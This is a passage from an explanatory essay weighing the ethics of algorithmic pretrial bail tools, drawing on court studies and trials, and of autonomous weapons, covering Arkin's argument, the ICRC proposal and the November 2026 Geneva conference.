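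"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" uses records of 758,027 defendants from New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a program on the criminal records and current charges of released defendants, then tested it on cases it had not seen. Judges' decisions differed most from the program's predictions for the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

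The records show outcomes only for people whom judges released, so nobody can look up whether a man who spent two months in jail would have come to court on every date if he had been released.

Kleinberg and colleagues first made a comparison that avoids the problem. Cases reached judges more or less by chance, depending on who was on duty, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of them. The outcomes for those released defendants were known, so the researchers could test which of them the program would have jailed, starting with those it rated riskiest. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The program could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more.

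To simulate the program making every decision, the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done. They gave them the same outcomes as released defendants with similar records. For every 1,000 defendants, the results were roughly these:

| Who decides | Detained | Miss a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Program, detaining as many people | 264 | 85 |
| Program, allowing as many missed dates | 154 | 113 |

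If each stay lasted two months, about the city's average, detaining 110 fewer people per 1,000 defendants would prevent a total of 18 years of jail time.

The estimate could be wrong if judges noticed something the records left out. Suppose judges always jailed young men with gang tattoos, and those men really were more likely to flee. The program would then estimate their risk from young men without tattoos and release too many. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested the worst case by assuming that every defendant even the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court if released. The program still kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates (about 16 fewer per 1,000 defendants) or 44.2% of its reduction in jailing (about 49 fewer detentions per 1,000).

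These figures come from before New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. The simulation also assumed that judges would always follow the program, and the researchers said they were not proposing to let algorithms make the decisions.

### What happened when judges received advice

Courts that adopted such tools almost always gave judges the output as advice. Judges often ignored it, according to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, so the tools have done little to reduce detention. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that introducing a tool in a large Texas county reduced detention by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months. Virginia's judges also came to rely less on a sentencing tool, according to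 *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026).

Randomised trials give better evidence of whether the advice improves decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk from age and eight facts about criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but they made no fewer mistakes. Following the recommendation automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a new crime.

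How much worse the tool was depends on how bad needless cash bail is. If it is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again, the judge clearly did better than the tool would have done alone. At lower ratios, the trial doesn't show which did better, and the tool didn't clearly do better at any ratio the researchers tried. The results cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, so they may change.

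In Utah's trial, which used the same scores in 9,855 cases, judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool recommended release but the judge set cash bail in 52.7% of all cases without the advice and 46.1% with it. These figures imply that, among defendants the tool would have released, about 80% faced cash bail without the advice and 72% with it. Whether the advice improved decisions again depends on the weight given to the harms of cash bail and needless detention. The more weight those harms get, the better the advice looks, because it made judges more lenient.

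Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score measures the wrong thing. Suppose two men each have a 30% chance of committing a crime if released without bail. Cash bail might prevent the first man from committing a crime but have no effect on the second, or even make him more likely to offend. They would get the same score, even though the court has a reason to require cash bail only for the first man.

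*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of a large mid-Atlantic city, seems to contradict the Wisconsin trial. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Overrides raised missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

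The two studies can both be right, because they made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so they tested only which was better at ranking defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations unchanged, including how many people should face cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many or too few of them. The evidence therefore gives a consequentialist a fairly good reason to let software rank defendants, but no reason to let its designers decide how many of them go to jail.

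### What a defendant is owed besides accuracy

A low-risk defendant in jail can complain that better software would have released him. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that judges tend to jail low-risk people who face serious charges and release high-risk people who face minor ones. The duties to avoid needless harm and to treat like cases alike both count against leaving such decisions to judges alone. Race complicates the duty to treat like cases alike, because in the New York simulation the program's basic version raised the minority share of detainees from 88.9% to 90.1%, although the researchers could adjust it to lower that share while keeping its other gains.

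Courts also owe defendants things that accurate prediction doesn't provide. A bail defendant has not been convicted, and the court is considering jail because of what he might do. One critic told The Intercept (2020) that statistical predictions "rob people of their individual stories". The complaint is vague, but a defendant's story can matter to the decision. The New York program's predictions relied heavily on earlier missed court dates, but a man may have missed one because he was in hospital. He needs a chance to say so to someone who can act on it. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld detention of dangerous federal defendants partly because the law gave them a hearing, a lawyer and written reasons.

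The stated reasons also have to be the real ones. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on judges' accounts of pretrial hearings in four large courts, found that judges invoked risk scores selectively to justify harsh decisions. A defendant who shows that his score is wrong gains little if the judge had other reasons for jailing him. Scores can also distort decisions towards leniency. In Kentucky, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because judges would face less blame if things went wrong. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even though the underlying predictions had not changed.

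Several of these complaints fail the three tests. The complaints about errors and racial bias fail the performance test. The objection that a court shouldn't jail people for crimes they haven't committed fails the official test, since it applies equally to a judge, so it counts against preventive detention itself. The claim that defendants are owed a hearing and honest reasons survives both tests, but it doesn't support every human decision. Utah's judges decided on paper, from the charges, a police statement and whatever criminal history they looked up, without hearing from the defendant or his lawyer.

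The consent test shows that the conflict lies in decisions to jail defendants, which is when their claim to a judge matters. Hardly any defendant would refuse release because a computer had ordered it.

### Who should decide about bail

Someone who ranks the duty first can let software release low-risk defendants immediately, but should require a judge to hear anyone who might go to jail. The judge could see the score, as long as she gives her own reasons and the defendant can challenge them. Police or prosecutors could still ask for a hearing before an automatic release, because the state also has duties to people the defendant might harm.

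This arrangement loses part of the possible gain. When Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of detainees constant, most of the reduction in missed court dates came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, not from releasing low-risk people. Software that can release people but not jail them can't produce that benefit. A duty-first court would accept the loss, much as courts accept that some guilty people go free.

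A consequentialist would go further and have a legislature decide how many people to detain, use software to rank defendants, and allow overrides only by judges who had shown they could improve on the software's decisions. About a tenth of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study qualified. Those judges said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, which the algorithm had no data on, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A hearing can reveal information the algorithm lacks, so even a consequentialist court has a reason to hold one when the judge is good at using that information.

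A legislator who is unsure which view is right could begin by letting the system release people automatically but requiring a hearing to detain them. A consequentialist could object that this leaves too many decisions to weak judges, but the court could test whether limiting their overrides reduced harm. Starting with automatic detention would be much harder to defend, because if it turned out to be wrong, some people would already have lost their jobs while waiting for a hearing.

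### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

The news site Anews explains that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A military drone isn't autonomous if its pilot chooses the targets.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known outcome-based argument for these weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). It runs roughly as follows:

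1. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians unlawfully because they are afraid, angry or exhausted, or want to protect themselves.
2. A machine has no such emotions and doesn't need to shoot first to survive.
3. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a soldier, and record what everyone did.
4. Therefore machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and civilians would be safer.

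Arkin doesn't claim that machines will be perfect, and he expects them to work alongside soldiers on narrow missions. His design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against written rules. The weapon may fire only if its orders require the attack and no rule forbids it.

Good evidence supports the first step. The US Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq found that very angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians. Arkin also points out that people under stress can fit new information to what they already expect. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's data showed it climbing.

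But software makes mistakes that have nothing to do with emotion. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system classified a British and an American aircraft as missiles, and Patriot batteries shot them down, killing three airmen. The crews could have stopped the launches, so these cases also show people trusting a machine too much. We can't infer from them how often newer weapons would make such errors.

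Some rules are also hard to write down. An attacker must distinguish a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle, and must notice when someone is trying to surrender. He must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but the law doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Before the 2026 conference in Geneva, the UN human rights office questioned whether machines could make such assessments. Arkin could reply that soldiers find them difficult too, and that armies could begin by using the weapons where there are no civilians. That would be safer, but it would remove most of the benefit, because weapons used only far from civilians can't protect many of them.

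Arkin's comparison also leaves out soldiers who use the same technology but still make the decision themselves. Better sensors and recordings would help them too. An army could even give them the ethical governor, with power to block an unlawful attack but not to start one. Only the advantage of not having to shoot first depends on removing people from danger, and a remotely operated weapon already keeps them out of danger when its communications work. So even if Arkin is right about soldiers, it doesn't follow that a fully autonomous weapon is the best replacement for them.

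### Estimating the harm from escalation and spread

Nobody can estimate the welfare effect of autonomous weapons as Waymo does for its cars, because armies don't publish how many attacks they make with these weapons or how many hit the wrong target. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. An enemy will also change tactics to fool the weapon, so a good record in one war may not predict how well it works in the next.

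The effects of autonomous weapons beyond individual attacks, such as escalation, could be larger than the effects of the difference in accuracy. Suppose two navies both use weapons that return fire automatically. One navy's weapon misreads a fishing boat's radar and fires, and the other's fires back before any officer can ask what happened. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning that American missiles were on their way and correctly judged it a false alarm. A machine with authority to retaliate would have needed a rule for a fault its designers hadn't foreseen. But one famous success is weak evidence that people generally prevent escalation, and people also start wars by mistake, as the *Vincennes* crew might have done.

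Competition may make such errors more likely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that races between developers create pressure to use AI systems before testing them adequately. A general who fears that an enemy's weapons react faster has a reason to remove human approval even if she would rather keep it.

The weapons may also spread to people who have no interest in following the laws of war. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could get autonomous weapons unless states prohibited them. An ethical governor would not help, because whoever captured or copied the weapon could remove the governor.

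Suppose law-abiding armies save 1,000 civilians a year by using autonomous weapons, while armed groups that copy them kill 1,500. The total effect is 500 extra deaths a year. A ban would give up the 1,000 lives the armies save, so it would reduce deaths overall only if it prevented more than 1,000 of the armed groups' killings. If the groups could build the weapons from commercial drones anyway, a ban might prevent only 300 killings, resulting in 700 more deaths than without a ban. Since nobody knows the real figures, an outcome-based argument for a ban needs evidence about how much it would slow the weapons' spread.

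### Duties in war, and whether they conflict

Opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to duties to act for moral reasons, to respect the people one kills and to ensure that someone answers for wrongful deaths. Duties can also support using these weapons. Commanders should not expose their own soldiers to unnecessary risk, and the laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians when choosing weapons. If an autonomous weapon were available and clearly killed fewer civilians, the duty to protect civilians would favour using it.

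If a future version of the weapons is predictable, the performance test removes the objection about unpredictability. The objections about escalation and the spread of the weapons remain after that test, but they belong in the welfare estimate.

The official test weakens the complaint that a machine kills someone because he fits a pattern. American drone operators have also killed people because their movements looked suspicious, without knowing their names. But an operator can notice that a man is lying wounded and spare him for that reason. A machine might spare him too, but only by detecting a feature in its data. Whether this difference matters depends on the arguments about respect.

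Consent is no help, because nobody asks people in a target area whether they accept the weapon.

The conflict is therefore strongest for weapons that select and attack people. It is much weaker for a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. The gun might hit an airliner by mistake, but when it works properly it doesn't select people to kill, and waiting for approval could let a missile sink the ship.

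### Banning some weapons and regulating others

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed rules that follow this distinction. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The suggested restrictions would limit the kinds of target, the length and area of an attack, and use around civilians, and would require that people be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

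The invented weapons below show how the proposal would probably work.

| Weapon | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that intercepts missiles | Restrict | It targets objects, in one place |
| A drone that hunts tanks in empty desert for an hour | Restrict | It targets military objects, within narrow limits |
| The same drone over a town for a week | Refuse this use | Civilians are present and the attack is too open-ended |
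| A drone that hunts people carrying rifles | Ban | It targets people |
| A weapon that revises its own targets after launch | Ban | Its users can't predict what it will attack |

The ban on targeting people works as a constraint. An army could not avoid it by showing that a particular drone would save lives. The restrictions on other weapons require someone to weigh the military advantage of an extra hour or a larger area against the added danger to civilians.

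The ban on unpredictable weapons and the ban on weapons that target people have different grounds. Better testing could take a weapon out of the unpredictable category, but it wouldn't make targeting people acceptable if the reason it's wrong is that a machine can't respect them. A treaty could state both bans in the same words, but governments that disagree about the reasons for them may later disagree about whether to relax them.

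The bans also need to define which targets they cover. A weapon that destroys a tank will kill the crew as surely as one aimed at infantry will kill soldiers. Supporters can reply that a tank is a military object whatever its crew are thinking, while a man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a hunter or someone about to surrender. This is a good argument about accuracy but a weaker one about respect, because the crew's lives matter as much as anyone's.

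A ban on unpredictable weapons also can't require that a weapon never make mistakes. If 1% of a weapon's attacks hit the wrong thing, 1,000 attacks will produce about ten mistakes. A commander who knows this can weigh those mistakes against the alternatives, and perhaps forbid the weapon near a school. If nobody can tell whether a weapon will mistakenly hit trees or ambulances, it is much more dangerous than a predictable weapon with the same average error rate.

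A deontologist would support the ban on targeting people even if the weapons became very accurate. A consequentialist could support it for now because a simple rule is easier to enforce than a case-by-case test and may slow escalation and the spread of the weapons. But she would reconsider if autonomous weapons spared many civilians and a ban did little to stop armed groups, so she would want the treaty reviewed regularly. There is a precedent in the 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before armies had come to depend on them.

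### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States tried to turn this proposal into law at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. An expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

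Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked for those negotiations to start at once, with a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some systems and regulate others. They argued that armies were already testing and using the weapons, and that further delay would let them become entrenched.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker result. States gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". It adds that most countries supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one.

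Both governments had explained their views before. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone who favours weighing consequences can find that phrase sensible, because the right amount of judgment differs between a missile defence system and a drone over a town. The phrase also lets the department decide what is appropriate. Russia has argued in papers to the expert group that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it doesn't specify whether a machine may select a person as its target.

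According to Anews, the ICRC said it "regrets" that the conference failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and urged states to act on the call by the 163. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

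The convention works by consensus, so any state that prefers the present law can block a new protocol. The ambulance board had the same problem when the service kept its dispatchers until everyone agreed to a change. Stop Killer Robots has identified the General Assembly as another possible forum, where a majority could start negotiations.

States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines took a similar route and produced a treaty outside the convention in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise bind most countries but not those whose armies are most likely to use them. It might still make the weapons harder to sell and their use harder to justify. A weaker agreement that the major powers accepted might prevent more deaths, but only if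 it changed what they did.

### Why the two cases come out differently

Someone who ranks duties first can apply much the same principle in both cases: software may stop people from imposing a grave harm, but may not impose one itself. A program may release a defendant whom a judge would have jailed, and an ethical governor may block an attack that a soldier would have made, but only a person may decide to jail the defendant or kill the enemy.

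A consequentialist has to treat the two cases differently. Years of court records and several field studies suggest that software ranks defendants by risk better than most judges do, so she can favour giving it more authority while testing how the court uses it. Armies have published no comparable evidence about autonomous weapons, and accuracy in the laboratory wouldn't show how enemies would respond.

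Some mistakes are also easier to remedy than others. A defendant whom a program wrongly refuses to release can get a hearing the next day, and a court can compensate him for the night in jail, but a person whom a weapon wrongly kills has no remedy. Wrongly releasing a dangerous defendant can also lead to someone's death, so automatic release needs a limit on risk.

Finally, a court can withdraw bail software and return the decisions to judges without asking anyone else. If a county in Utah adopts a bad program, neighbouring counties don't need to adopt it in self-defence. A country that adopts autonomous weapons may cause its rivals to do the same, and may then be unable to give them up safely on its own. Restricting the weapons before armies depend on them therefore matters more than a similar restriction on bail software, even to someone who thinks both might eventually outperform people.
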